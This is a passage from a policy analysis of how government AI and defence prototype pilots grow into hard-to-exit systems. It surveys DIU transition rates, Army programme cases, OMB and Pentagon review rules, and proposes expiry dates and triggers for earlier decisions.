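The department has tried to fill the gap by asking its contracting staff for a list each year. In the fiscal 2023 results, GAO identified 48 entries for standard production contracts that had followed prototypes without a new competition, but only seven were actually standard production contracts. Most of the 48 were OTAs, either for production or for more prototyping. Officials said they had accidentally left a field out of the data request. The low count therefore reflects poor records and doesn't mean that 41 prototypes failed. The department agreed with GAO's recommendation to track these contracts systematically,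 but GAO still lists the recommendation as open.

GAO also examined 18 weapon programmes that had used prototype OTAs. Ten had awarded or planned to award separate standard contracts instead of using the follow-on shortcut. Two planned to use the shortcut, although the Army was still considering it for one of them. Two satellite programmes would stay on prototype agreements, three programmes had not decided, and the Army had cancelled one.

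The shortcut therefore seems to matter less for large weapons than one might expect from the law. Officials preferred standard contracts partly because these let the government see more of a company's costs and end the contract without the company's consent. But a programme can switch to a standard contract and keep the same supplier, so counting the legal route each programme took doesn't show whether another company had a fair chance to win the work.

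Nobody can calculate a survival rate from the 18 programmes either, because GAO chose them from its yearly reviews of the department's most expensive weapon systems. A small prototype that failed after six months would never have appeared in those reviews. Most of the outcomes were also still only planned. Two of the three undecided programmes, a laser and a microwave weapon for air defence, had already put equipment in the field.

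### The Defense Innovation Unit's transition rate

The Defense Innovation Unit (DIU) keeps a better count of its own projects. It made 450 prototype awards in fiscal years 2016 to 2023, and 62 of them led to production. GAO's report on OTAs gives the rate as about 14%. GAO's *Defense Innovation Unit* (2025) gives DIU's own figure of 51% for the same 62 successes.

The denominator for the lower figure is the number of awards, including those for prototypes that companies were still building. The denominator for the higher figure is the number of projects with at least one completed prototype. If DIU pays four companies to build rival prototypes and the military buys one, the rate is 25% by award and 100% by project.

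Doug Beck, DIU's former director, gave the latest rate in *Science, Technology, and Innovation Posture* (2025), his testimony to a House subcommittee. He reported 13 more transitions in fiscal 2024 and a cumulative rate of 56%.

| Through fiscal year | Prototype awards | Transitions | Share of all awards | DIU's own rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 450 | 62 | 14% | 51% |
| 2024 | 531 | 75 | 14% | 56% |

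DIU's own rate is closer to what most people would mean by how often pilots grow, since an unfinished prototype hasn't yet had the chance to. But it probably overstates DIU's success a little, because it would leave out projects that stopped before completing a prototype.

Some prototypes also take years to lead to a production contract. Two companies finished prototypes of a small underwater drone for the Navy in 2019, and only one had a production contract by the end of fiscal 2023. Defense News (2024) reported that this contract was worth up to $350 million, the largest ever to result from DIU's work. An analyst who checked in 2021 would have counted the project as one that ended without a production contract.

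DIU officials told GAO that a rate of about 50% reflected a reasonable amount of risk. They added that a prototype can work and still not be bought because the programme office can't secure long-term funding. Such cases are hard to reconcile with a strong claim about lock-in, since even a successful trial didn't lead to a purchase.

Some of the successes, though, may have been close to settled in advance. Before DIU took on a project to give troops targeting information from open sources, its military partner had included money for the production award in future budgets. The prototype was finished in 2023, and DIU reported a production agreement in November 2024. By 2025, according to Beck, DIU required every project to have a "pathway to scale", meaning a partner that could credibly take it further. The requirement is sensible, because a prototype that nobody can afford to buy is mostly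 a waste. But a high transition rate could then reflect careful selection of projects, or decisions that officials had in effect made before the trial.

The rate can also miss dependence. DIU's Harmonious Rook project uses AI and commercial data to detect deliberate disruption of satellite navigation. GAO reports that in November 2024, three of the project's four prototypes were supplying data for operations in several organisations. DIU counts a transition only when a completed prototype results in a production or service contract, so military staff could come to rely on a prototype long before it appeared in the statistics.

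Other offices count differently. The Army Applications Laboratory's *Performance Report* (2025) gives a rate of 52%, almost identical to DIU's, but that rate includes technology that went directly to soldiers.

DIU may be changing how it measures transition. In testimony titled *Science, Technology, and Innovation Posture* (2026), Beck's successor, West, gave no transition rate and called combat power in the hands of troops "the only measure of transition that matters". In July, West promised public scorecards that would include fielded capabilities, according to DefenseScoop's *DIU aims to reduce the military’s ‘cost per kill’* (2026). These would show more about use than a count of contracts does, though a fielded system can still be a mistake.

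### Two Army programmes that changed course

The Army's howitzer program is the clearest example of a trial working as intended. In 2019 the Army signed a prototype OTA to give its existing Paladin howitzer a longer range by replacing the turret and gun tube. Tests showed that the new parts could not withstand repeated firing because the extra force exceeded their design limits. The Army paused testing in December 2022, decided that further development wasn't justified, and cancelled the effort in 2023. It still wanted a longer-range gun, and GAO reports that by September 2025 it was considering buying one that companies already made.

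This failure was unusually easy to recognise because the gun broke, and nobody could argue that the users just needed more training. The Army also still had the Paladin. An agency with a mediocre summarising tool is unlikely to get such a clear result, and may no longer have the staff to do the work the old way.

The Army took much longer to change course on the headset. It had given Microsoft a production agreement worth up to $21.9 billion, and it bought 5,000 headsets in 2022. Early versions reportedly gave soldiers headaches, eyestrain and nausea. The Defense Department's inspector general warned in 2022 that the Army hadn't properly defined how it would measure whether soldiers accepted the headset, and that it could waste the full $21.9 billion on equipment soldiers might not want to use (Congressional Research Service, *Army’s Integrated Visual Augmentation System (IVAS)*, 2025). After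 that warning, the Army bought 5,000 of an improved version in 2023.

The Army then reduced the programme and approved the transfer of Microsoft's contract to the defence company Anduril in April 2025. It also opened a competition for a successor. Anduril received $159 million to develop a prototype and the start-up Rivet received $195 million, according to DefenseScoop's *Army awards more than $350M in contracts for Soldier Borne Mission Command* (2025). A third company, Elbit Systems of America, joined later. DefenseScoop's *Anduril redesigns tech for Army's Soldier Borne Mission Command program* (2026) reports that the Army has scrapped the old programme, and that an Anduril executive thinks the Army could choose a supplier for production in fiscal 2028.

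By April 2025, the Army had committed $1.4 billion, about 6% of the original ceiling. That was a lot to spend on learning that the headset made people feel sick, but the huge production agreement did not force the Army to buy a product that soldiers disliked. The Army was able to replace the original supplier, and it will be able to compare several companies' headsets before it buys again.

Anduril may have had an advantage in the new competition because its software was already in the old headset and it had taken over the contract. Its founder instead points to the eight years and hundreds of millions of dollars of its own money that the company spent on the technology, though both explanations could be true.

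The Army's continued interest in headsets probably doesn't show capability lock-in, which would mean it was unable to give up a capability it already had. Soldiers had complained about the old headsets and had little reason to build their work around them, so the Army could presumably have gone without. It wanted a capability it had never properly had.

### Civilian pilots that stopped

There is much less evidence about civilian AI. The federal inventory shows how many uses agencies classed as pilots in 2025, but a single year's list can't show how many later stopped. No published count of abandoned civilian AI pilots seems to exist. Software companies and consultants quote high failure rates for AI projects, but they often sell products or services meant to prevent those failures, and their figures mostly describe private firms.

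ACT-IAC's *Pilots to Production* (2026) is a more useful source, though it covers government technology pilots in general and gives no failure rate. Volunteers from government and industry wrote it from case studies and interviews. They conclude that many pilots with encouraging early results stall before production, usually because of problems with governance, security approval, procurement or preparing staff rather than with the technology. Some of the volunteers presumably work for companies that would benefit from smoother purchasing, but DIU officials gave GAO a similar account of why working prototypes stall.

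ACT-IAC also treats scope creep as a threat to pilots. When stakeholders press teams to add features before the basic system works, the pilot becomes slower and more complicated and never produces a clear result. Unplanned growth can therefore end a pilot as well as entrench it. A tool becomes harder to remove as it gains users who like it, but it may fail before anyone relies on it if the team keeps adding half-finished features.

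### Why famous cases mislead

Researchers and journalists usually learn about a pilot because it became large, expensive or controversial. Suppose governments run 1,000 pilots, and five grow to tens of thousands of users. If four of those five and five of the other 995 attract public attention, then four of the nine well-known pilots (44%) grew that large, compared with 0.5% of all pilots. A reader who knew only the well-known cases would overestimate the chance of such growth almost 90-fold.

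Large failures become famous too. People know about the headset because of the $21.9 billion, and its history is little help in predicting how a $2 million chatbot trial will end. Small pilots that stopped without a dispute are the most likely to be missing from the record.

A complete list of pilots would correct this bias but wouldn't be enough to measure lock-in. For example, two agencies might each run 100 pilots and get good results from half of them.

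| Result and decision | Agency A | Agency B |
|---|---|---|
| Good result, continued | 45 | 25 |
| Good result, stopped | 5 | 25 |
| Bad result, continued | 5 | 25 |
| Bad result, stopped | 45 | 25 |

Both agencies have a conversion rate of 50%, but Agency A nearly always acts on its pilots' results, while Agency B's decisions bear little relation to them. DIU's 56% would fit either pattern. Detecting lock-in requires finding out how many pilots with bad results continued, and whether they continued because leaving had become too expensive. The reason matters because Agency B could be locked in or just badly run.

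### Can most pilots end while a few become very hard to leave?

An AI pilot needs security approval, a budget and willing users before an agency can depend on it, and many pilots never get all three. The few that do become part of people's work, and the same approvals and budgets then make them harder to replace.

Even rare lock-in can be expensive. Suppose an agency runs 100 pilots at $1 million each, ends 95, and expands the other five into systems that cost $100 million a year each. One of the five turns out to be useless, but the agency can't quickly stop relying on it. Only 1% of the pilots led to lock-in, but that one system wastes as much each year as all 100 pilots cost together.

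Software that people use every day may reach this point sooner than hardware does. A company that has built one good missile still needs a factory, parts suppliers and a maintenance plan before an army can depend on thousands of them. Officials told GAO that large hardware programmes often aren't ready for production when the prototype ends, and that the follow-on shortcut works better for smaller projects such as a software application. The delays are frustrating, but they give officials time to reconsider. With software, an office can sometimes go from 50 users to 5,000 by issuing accounts, as Maven's rapid growth suggests.

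The government's new system for background investigations is a software project that continued despite poor progress. The Defense Department signed a prototype OTA for it in 2018 and planned full deployment in 2019. After several delays, the responsible agency still made a production award in 2021, and had committed $324 million by April 2025. GAO had found that the agency lacked a reliable schedule and cost estimate. This may not be lock-in, because most federal agencies rely on these investigations and finishing a late system can be better than starting again. But it contrasts with the howitzer project, which ended because of poor results.

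Software may lock a government in earlier, but there are good arguments that hardware locks it in for longer once an army has bought it at scale. Armies keep some hardware for decades, and a factory or a fleet of vehicles is much harder to replace than a model that sends text through a standard connection. The Pentagon moved most of its classified work off Claude in about half a year, whereas the Army will have spent about a decade trying to get a usable headset if it chooses one in fiscal 2028.

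The comparison may also not be quite the relevant one. The headset contained a lot of software, but soldiers mostly wore it in tests and could take it off. It probably matters more whether people use a system for urgent work and whether they can still do that work without it.

### What data would settle the question

A useful dataset would include every pilot from the day it started, so that it covered pilots that ended quietly as well as famous successes. For each one, the agency would record the test it had set in advance, the result, the number of active users each month, the estimated exit cost and whether staff could still do the work the old way. Researchers would then follow all the pilots for perhaps five years, including those that changed supplier or shrank without ending.

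Researchers could then compare pilots that had performed equally badly. If agencies continued 40% of the poor software pilots but only 20% of the poor hardware ones, that would support the idea that software locks agencies in faster than hardware, provided the two groups were similar in cost and number of users. If the difference disappeared once researchers accounted for daily use and the loss of older methods, those factors would explain it better.

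Researchers would need about 80 poor software pilots and 80 poor hardware pilots to reliably tell a rate of 40% from one of 20%. If half of all pilots did badly, that would mean about 320 pilots in total. DIU made 81 prototype awards in fiscal 2024. At that rate, it would take about four years to supply enough pilots, even if they were split equally between software and hardware. Civilian agencies could probably supply the software half much sooner.

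The Defense Department could start by recording the number of the original prototype agreement on every production contract that follows from it. That would show how often prototypes lead to production contracts, a figure it now lacks. It would still need the test results to know whether it had bought the right systems.

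## Which reviews exist now and what they miss

Better records could show how often governments keep bad pilots going, but someone must also be required to read those records and act on them. The United States, Britain and the European Union all have rules that require an official's approval for an AI system, a contract or a weapon. Most of these rules apply when an agency first buys or deploys something, so a pilot that grows afterwards may never be reviewed by anyone who could stop it.

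A year after the agency began its trial of the document-summarising tool, the tool has 400 users instead of 50 and its rankings influence whose complaints get answered, although nobody approved either change.

### Civilian rules on using AI

The main rules for civilian agencies are in OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), a White House budget office memorandum known as M-25-21. Its strictest duties apply to "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect things like people's rights, safety or access to important services. Before deploying such a system, an agency must test it and assess its likely effects. Someone in the agency who did not help develop the system must review the assessment, and an official must sign to accept the risk. Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to document that they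 were doing this, and must safely stop using any high-impact system that does not comply.

Pilots are exempt from the normal practices under certain conditions. The pilot must be limited in scale and duration. The agency's chief AI officer must certify it, and the agency must keep a central record of the certification. People who may interact with the system should be able to opt in or out when possible. The agency must still follow the normal practices where practical.

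OMB sets no numerical threshold for "limited" and no expiry date for the certificate. A pilot is supposed to lose its exemption and take on the full duties once it stops being small or short. But someone has to notice the change, and the chief AI officer may have only a certificate for 50 users to go on.

The rules for waivers are much tighter than those for pilots. If an agency wants to skip some of the duties for a high-impact system, its chief AI officer must justify the waiver in writing, recertify it every year, report it to OMB within 30 days and publish a summary. None of these requirements applies to the certificate for a pilot project, so an agency that would struggle to justify a waiver has a reason to keep calling its system a pilot.

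Dependence on a tool could also make a waiver easier to get. One permitted ground is that following the rules would create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". If the agency has let its human readers go, switching off the summarising tool for three months of testing might well be such an impediment.

M-25-21 addresses growth in one place. An impact assessment must include plans for reassessing an AI system after a "significant modification", which includes a significant change in its context, scope or purpose. This could have prompted a reassessment when the tool moved into complaints, if there had been an assessment to update. But the tool probably wasn't high-impact at first, because it summarised documents for analysts who still read the originals, and as a pilot it would have been exempt anyway.

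An advisory tool can also become high-impact without any change to the software. In August 2026 the Office of Personnel Management, the government's human resources agency, said that using AI to support the evaluation of job applicants probably falls outside the high-impact category, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026). M-25-21 presumes that pre-employment screening is high-impact, but an agency can rebut this by documenting that the AI's output isn't a principal basis for the decision. This exemption is reasonable if staff read every application. But if a tool ranks 400 applicants and staff later get busier and read only the top 40, the ranking has in effect rejected the other 360, while the agency's paperwork still describes a tool that assists human judgement.

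### Contract terms against lock-in

A companion memorandum, OMB's *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (M-25-22, 2025), covers buying AI. Agencies must include contract terms that reduce the risk that switching suppliers becomes too expensive. These terms can include portable data and models, rights to code produced under the contract, transparent prices and a requirement that the supplier share its knowledge. Agencies must also be able to keep testing the system, and should do so with data the supplier cannot see.

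These rules apply to contracts from solicitations issued on or after 30 September 2025. They also apply when an agency uses an option to renew or extend an older contract after that date, but not when it only adds users. If the summarising contract runs until 2028 and lets the agency add accounts at a fixed price, the agency could go from 50 users to 5,000 without having to reopen the terms.

OMB also tells agencies to decide, where practicable, what would make them retire an AI system. It lists changes in cost, agency needs, the supplier's requirements or the model's performance as possible signs that an agency should reconsider, but it doesn't list growth in use. It also tells agencies to consider requiring suppliers to notify them before adding new features. Such a notice could have drawn attention to the ranking feature in the summarising tool, if the agency had asked for one.

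The lock-in terms in M-25-22 cover only dependence on suppliers, so they would not help an agency that had let its human readers go.

OMB's list of memoranda showed no replacement for either document by late June 2026. The one relevant addition is OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), which sets terms for large language model contracts. Under the memorandum, agencies should add these terms to existing contracts before using any option to extend those contracts. The memorandum expires after two years unless OMB's director decides otherwise, but OMB doesn't require a similar end date on the certificate for an AI pilot.

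Neither M-25-21 nor M-25-22 covers AI that is a component of a national security system. That category includes systems for commanding military forces, so it almost certainly includes Maven.

### Defence reviews and the lighter routes

The Defense Department reviews its largest weapon programmes most thoroughly. A programme on the "major capability" route goes through technology development, system development and production, with a milestone decision between phases. At each milestone, an official must review the whole programme before deciding whether it can continue.

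AI software will often take a lighter route. GAO describes a "middle tier" with two branches for equipment the department wants quickly. Rapid prototyping is meant to demonstrate a new capability in realistic conditions within five years. Rapid fielding is meant to start production within six months and finish within five years, typically with fewer reviews. A military department can also give troops the product of rapid prototyping as an interim solution. Units could then train with it and give up their previous equipment years before the production decision.

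The software pathway has no production milestone in the usual sense, because developers keep releasing new versions. The 2020 instruction that set it up requires the military sponsor and the users to assess at least once a year whether the software has been worth the investment. Such an assessment is useful for a system already in use, and few of the other checks include one. But the sponsor and users are the ones who wanted the software, and they have little reason to consider whether another supplier could do better.

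A year may also be a long time between assessments. Harper (2026) reports in *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* that new guidance on "Accelerated Mission Software" took effect on 8 September. If AI lets a team add a function in days, one yearly assessment might have to cover dozens of new uses.

A pilot may not follow any of these routes. A command that pays for a few hundred accounts from its operating budget is buying a service, and might not consider it an acquisition programme.

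The approval thresholds for prototype and production OTAs apply whichever route a programme takes, but they depend on the expected cost of each award. If 50 offices each sign a separate $3 million agreement for the same product, the department spends $150 million, though each agreement is far below the $100 million threshold. Under a licence that covers a whole service, the number of users can also grow at no extra cost and without further approval.

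*Under new management* (Williams, 2026) reports that Hegseth created a direct reporting portfolio manager for unmanned offensive and defensive systems in July 2026. As with the portfolio acquisition executives, this should make approvals easier to trace. But the manager will presumably also be under pressure to deliver drones quickly, which would make it harder for them to stop a drone programme.

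### The Pentagon's 2026 AI strategy

Hegseth's AI strategy of January 2026 is meant to get AI through these reviews faster. It aims to give staff the newest commercial models within 30 days of public release. It also set up a board that can waive requirements that delay AI projects, unless the law imposes them. Hegseth argued that moving too slowly was a greater risk than using imperfectly aligned AI.

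The board can't waive the written findings for large OTAs, because Congress requires them. But many testing and certification rules are the department's own, so the board can waive them, and these rules are the most likely to reveal that a system works badly.

The 30-day goal also affects how long a review stays useful. Suppose a supplier releases a new model every three months and the department adopts each one within a month. By the end of a thorough four-month test, staff would already have stopped using the model being tested. Officials could still learn from the test how people use the system, but they would learn less about the current model's errors.

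In June, President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which told national security agencies to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". It also gave officials 90 days to write a policy on governing AI in national security systems that is consistent, to the extent appropriate, with civilian rules such as M-25-21. The policy could fill a large gap, but if it copies the civilian exemption for pilots, it will have the same weakness as the civilian rules.

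Agency heads must also review their AI guidance every year, but they don't have to review each system that often.

NSPM-11 contains a much stricter review for a different purpose. It requires agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies. An agency that needs to keep such a company can make an exception for up to a year, and its head must report the exception in writing to two of the president's senior advisers within 30 days. Agencies need no such exception for a pilot that has outgrown its original purpose.

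### Directive 3000.09 and software that recommends targets

The Pentagon issued Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomy in weapons, in 2012 and revised it in 2023. The entry *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* in AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, summarises the directive's rules on testing and on people's ability to intervene if a weapon behaves in unintended ways. Some autonomous weapons need a senior review before formal development and another before fielding, according to an article from DoD ManTech, the Pentagon's manufacturing technology programme.

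The reviewers, who include the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and two under secretaries, can refuse approval. A working group gathers the information they need, but the Pentagon official Michael Horowitz told Breaking Defense (2023) that the senior reviewers were "ultimately making the call". An approved weapon also needs a new review if its algorithms, missions or targets change substantially. On paper, this requirement is one of the best protections against unplanned growth in any of these rules.

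The deputy secretary can waive the review when the military need is urgent. A law recorded by AGORA requires the department to tell Congress about any waiver within 30 days and explain why it was granted and how long it should last.

The 2023 definitions leave out software like Maven. An autonomous weapon, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. If an operator selects the targets, the weapon is semi-autonomous, even when software finds, tracks and prioritizes them. Semi-autonomous weapons have to follow the directive's testing rules but generally don't need the senior review. A data platform with no weapon attached may not count as a weapon system.

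NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reports that the directive does not cover the use of AI or specific protocols for testing it. This seems too broad, because the directive's testing rules apply to weapons with AI inside them, but it is a fair description of AI that helps people choose targets from a separate platform.

Suppose an officer spends 20 minutes on each recommended target and rejects one in five. A year later, the same officer spends 30 seconds on each and rejects one in a thousand. The officer selected every target in both years, so the change does not trigger a senior review of the software. The directive is supposed to ensure "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not require anyone to report that the level is falling.

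The think tank CSIS argues in *Defining Autonomy* for a broader definition of a weapon system, one that includes the software that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike, as well as the drone or missile. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, also finds that people disagree about what an autonomous weapon is, but favours a smaller update. CSIS is right that software can shape a strike as much as the missile does. But a very broad definition could be hard to apply, because maps and weather forecasts also influence strikes, and three senior officials can't review everything.

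NSPM-11 ordered a new version of the directive by 3 September 2026 and a review every year after that. Anyone relying on the 2023 definitions should check whether a newer version has changed them.

### Pilot guidance, British gateways and EU testing limits

A 2016 GAO report on a trial to reduce paperwork for recipients of federal money set out five practices for designing pilots. An agency should set clear and measurable objectives, explain how it will collect data and assess the results, and plan the analysis in detail. It should also set criteria for deciding whether and how to scale up, and keep talking to the people affected. Setting criteria for scaling would help most with lock-in, because an agency would have to say what results would justify expanding to 2,000 users before it had 400. But GAO can only recommend these practices, and it often examines a programme only when Congress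 asks.

GSA's guide for civilian agencies is also voluntary. It advises agencies to write contracts that require models to be testable, because models often arrive as black boxes. It also suggests building a prototype under the simplified acquisition threshold, the contract value below which federal buying rules are lighter. This is a sensible way to keep a trial cheap, but it means an agency may choose its first supplier with the least scrutiny and then learn to work with that supplier's product.

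British governments have used gateway reviews for large projects since the early 2000s. Independent reviewers assess a project at up to six points, including the business case, the investment decision and the launch. At the last review, when the project is in operation, they check whether it has delivered its benefits. The reviewers advise the official responsible for the project and cannot stop it themselves, though the Treasury can refuse to fund it.

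A gateway review after launch could catch growth that an American milestone decision would miss. But reviewers mainly judge how likely a project is to deliver what it promised, on time and within budget. The NHS data platform's Green rating in 2025 could be correct even if the platform is very hard to leave. The £1 Covid-19 work would have been far too cheap to count as a major project, although British departments need Treasury approval for novel or contentious spending, whatever the amount.

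The EU's AI Act has the firmest time limit. A provider can test certain high-risk systems, such as tools for recruitment or deciding on benefits, on real cases for up to six months before putting them on the market. It can extend the test once, by up to six months, if it tells the regulator why. It generally needs people's informed consent, and must be able to reverse or disregard the system's predictions and decisions. The regulator approves the test plan, sometimes by not objecting within 30 days, and can suspend or end the test.

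These limits apply to products that are not yet on the market. If a ministry tries out a finished recruitment tool with 50 users, that counts as use, so the six-month limit doesn't apply. Other duties for high-risk systems should apply, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying many of them beyond the original date of August 2026. The Act also excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so it wouldn't cover a European version of Maven.

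### Growth that no review would catch

| Check | Trigger | Decider | Power to stop | Gap for a growing pilot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M-25-21 | Deploying high-impact AI | Agency officials and the chief AI officer | Yes | A pilot's certificate has no user limit or expiry date |
| M-25-22 | New solicitation, option or extension | The agency buying the system | Yes, by not signing or extending | Adding users or tasks under an existing contract |
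| Milestone decisions | Next phase of a major programme | Senior acquisition official | Yes | Most pilots never become major programmes |
| Rapid prototyping and fielding | Key steps of the effort | Acquisition officials | Yes | Troops may depend on a prototype before a production decision |
| Software pathway | Yearly assessment of value | Sponsor and users | Indirect, by withdrawing support | The sponsor judges its own system |
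| OTA approvals | Expected cost above $100 million or $500 million | Senior contracting or acquisition official | Yes, before the award | Many small awards, or more use at no extra cost |
| Directive 3000.09 (2023) | Developing, fielding or substantially changing some autonomous weapons | Senior Pentagon officials | Yes | Software that only recommends targets |
| GAO's pilot practices | None | The agency | None | Agencies can ignore them |
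| British gateway reviews | Set stages of a large project | Project owner and Treasury, on reviewers' advice | The Treasury can refuse money | Cheap pilots, and projects that deliver well but are hard to leave |
| EU testing limits | Testing certain high-risk AI before sale | National regulator | Yes | Products already on sale, and military systems |

The summarising tool probably would not have triggered any of these checks, though M-25-21 may by now require the agency to treat it as high-impact. Most of the checks respond to a new contract, a large sum or a new phase, whereas the tool grew through new accounts, a new feature and a change in which files people open first. A supplier's price rise is more likely than these checks to force a decision, as the end of the $1 trials did.

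Officials can also pass every check in the table without estimating what it would cost to stop using the system. OMB's memo M-25-22 comes closest to requiring an estimate, because it tells agencies to look for signs of lock-in when suppliers demonstrate their products. But the agency hasn't used the product at that point, so it can examine the data formats but can't know which skills its staff will lose by relying on it.

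Several checks also give the decision, or most of the evidence for it, to people who want the system to continue. OMB encourages agencies to let the official responsible for an AI system's results also accept its risks. This has advantages, because that official will know the system well and will live with the consequences. But to end the system, they would have to explain to colleagues why they are losing a tool they use every day.

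### The officials' case for lighter review

Officials who want fewer reviews argue that the costs of delay are easy to overlook. In the White House (2025) release announcing the two civilian memoranda, Greg Barbaccia blamed "unnecessary bureaucracy and outdated procurement processes" for a widening gap in the government's adoption of AI. The military argument is more urgent, because a defence approved next year can't protect people on a base that drones are attacking this month. *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits* (Vincent, 2026) quotes a spokesperson for the Pentagon's counter-drone task force, who said that it would "not accept a slow-moving bureaucracy when faced with a fast-moving threat". *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) reports that Hegseth has since reissued guidance meant to reform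 the long approval processes for counter-drone weapons.

Reviewing every pilot before it starts could waste a lot of money. Suppose a government runs 100 pilots, and 60 of them would produce tools worth $200,000 a month each. Delaying all 100 for a three-month review would cost $36 million in lost benefits, plus the reviewers' time. The reviews would be worthwhile if they prevented one system from wasting $100 million a year, but not if they only found minor faults in the paperwork. Reviewers would also have to judge the systems when they knew least about them.

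Heavy rules can also drive suppliers away. Companies that don't usually work for the government have told GAO that the barriers include the complexity and cost of meeting the government's special terms. OTAs let the government and a company start from "a blank sheet of paper", but this flexibility can reduce oversight of the company's costs.

In NSPM-11, the White House blames earlier bureaucracy for "dangerous dependencies on single vendors". The Claude case is good evidence for this, because faster approval of the other three suppliers' models for classified networks would have given the Pentagon more choice and made leaving Claude easier. A slow review can therefore cause lock-in, even though reviews might be expected to prevent it.

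This is a strong argument for approving rival products quickly. It is a much weaker argument against reviewing a system that people already use, because they can keep using it while officials decide whether to expand it. The review would still have a downside if officials stopped issuing new accounts in the meantime. During the campaign against Iran, for example, a unit that urgently needed Maven might have had to wait.

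## How to design a review that comes before exit is too costly

A review can stop a bad AI system only if the agency still has time to replace it. Officials who design the review should therefore start from the date when leaving the system stops being worthwhile and work backwards.

### Working back from the last useful date

In the earlier invented case, keeping a bad system would cost the agency $40 million. The exit cost starts at $5 million, grows by 15% a month and passes $40 million after 14.9 months. A review in month 14 might seem early enough, but an agency can rarely leave on the day it decides to. Suppose it needs six months to arrange a replacement, and staff go on building their work around the system in the meantime. Then

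latest decision = month when exit cost passes the loss from staying − months needed to replace the system

which gives 14.9 − 6 = 8.9. If officials make such decisions at monthly meetings, the last useful meeting is in month 8.

| Month of decision | Month of exit | Exit cost if use keeps growing | Exit cost if growth stops at the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 9 | $17.6 million | $7.6 million |
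| 6 | 12 | $26.8 million | $11.6 million |
| 8 | 14 | $35.4 million | $15.3 million |
| 9 | 15 | $40.7 million | $17.6 million |
| 12 | 18 | $61.9 million | $26.8 million |

Deciding in month 8 saves the agency less than $5 million compared with staying, and the bad system keeps making mistakes for another six months. The agency would do better to decide in month 6 if it has results by then. It could also save a lot by blocking new users, tasks and connections once it has decided to leave. But staff may still grow more dependent on the system out of habit during such a freeze, so it would be risky to delay the review on the assumption that the freeze will work perfectly.

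The deadline depends heavily on both numbers in the formula. If the exit cost grows by 5% a month, the agency can wait until month 36. At 30%, it has to decide in month 1, before it has learned much. If security approval for a replacement takes 12 months, the deadline in the original case moves from month 8 to month 2. If approval takes 18 months, no review date is early enough, so the agency should start getting a second product approved before the pilot begins.

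Nobody will know the growth rate at the start, so the agency should estimate the exit cost again every few months. If it rises from $5 million to $9 million in three months, it is growing by about 22% a month and at that rate will pass $40 million before month 11. In that case, the agency has to decide by month 4.

### Events that should trigger an earlier decision

A single event can make a pilot harder to exit than months of ordinary use would. So an agency should also have to make a decision about the pilot when it gets a new type of task, more users than planned or a link to another system. The same should apply when staff are about to lose the manual fallback, or when people start to treat the system's advice as a decision.

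The number of users is the easiest thing to limit. If an agency approved 50 users, its administrator can set the software to refuse a 51st account, so the limit works even if nobody notices the growth. Links to other systems are almost as easy to limit, since somebody usually has to grant the tool access to each one.

New tasks are harder to spot in a general-purpose tool, because staff can start one by typing a different request. Someone could read a random sample of requests each month. If a new use makes up 3% of requests, a sample of 100 has a 95% chance of including at least one example.

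The manual fallback can disappear through staffing or equipment decisions that people running the pilot never see. In September 2026 the Army's III Armored Corps began turning in its old battlefield network, which the Army had been fielding since 2004, in exchange for part of Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2), a new system for sharing battlefield data. According to DefenseScoop's *III Armored Corps receiving baseline NGC2 capabilities* (2026), the corps was the first unit to make this exchange under a combined fielding process, and was initially getting only two of NGC2's four layers, for carrying data and for computing.

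The exchange may well be sensible, because the old network was ageing, running two networks costs money, and the new antennas and servers could presumably work with more than one company's software. But once a corps has handed in its old equipment and trained on the new, going back takes much longer. If the Army wanted to review whether to keep NGC2, it would need to do so before the first handover.

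The hardest change to detect is when reviewers start following a tool's advice without checking it. They may reject fewer recommendations because they have stopped checking or because the tool has improved. A supervisor could find out which by planting 20 known errors a month and correcting any that reviewers miss before anyone acts on them. If reviewers catch 18 in the first month and 9 in the sixth, they are relying on the tool much more, even if they still sign every form.

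A trigger can lead to a short decision instead of a full review. The official in charge could have two weeks to approve the change, refuse it or bring the main decision forward, and staff would hold off on the change until the official decides. If every small change led to a month of paperwork, staff would soon learn not to report small changes.

### Who decides, and what happens if nobody does

Before the pilot starts, officials should write down what counts as success. Most trials need only one main measure with a minimum level, such as 10% more finished files per analyst with no increase in errors. Experiments suggest that people find it easier to stop if they have set such a minimum in advance. The agency should also state how high the exit cost can get before it becomes a concern.

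The person who decides whether the pilot continues should not have proposed it or manage the staff who use the tool. They need authority over its funding, because a reviewer who can only advise may be ignored. The sponsor should still present the case for continuing, because an outsider can easily miss benefits that are obvious to the people doing the work.

Permission to use the system should expire unless someone signs a renewal by the deadline. This shifts the burden of persuasion from the system's critics to its supporters. It also prevents the system from continuing just because everyone was too busy to make a decision, which is common.

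An expiry date works badly if it leaves too little time to find a replacement, as happened with Palantir's NHS contract. An agency can avoid this by making its contract last longer than its permission to use the system. In the $40 million case, permission would end in month 8 and the contract in month 14. If nobody renewed the permission, the agency would still have six months of paid service while it moved to something else.

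Expiry dates have a mixed record in other areas of government. When the US Congress passed the Patriot Act in 2001, it set 16 surveillance powers to expire at the end of 2005. It then made 14 permanent in 2006 and extended the other two several times before they lapsed in 2020. Since 1977 Texas has required its legislature to vote periodically on whether most state agencies should continue, and it has abolished or merged dozens of them. This may be partly because permanent staff examine each agency before the vote. Laws and agencies are very different from software trials, but both examples suggest that an expiry date mainly guarantees a decision, and the quality of that decision depends on who prepares it.

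### Keeping exit possible

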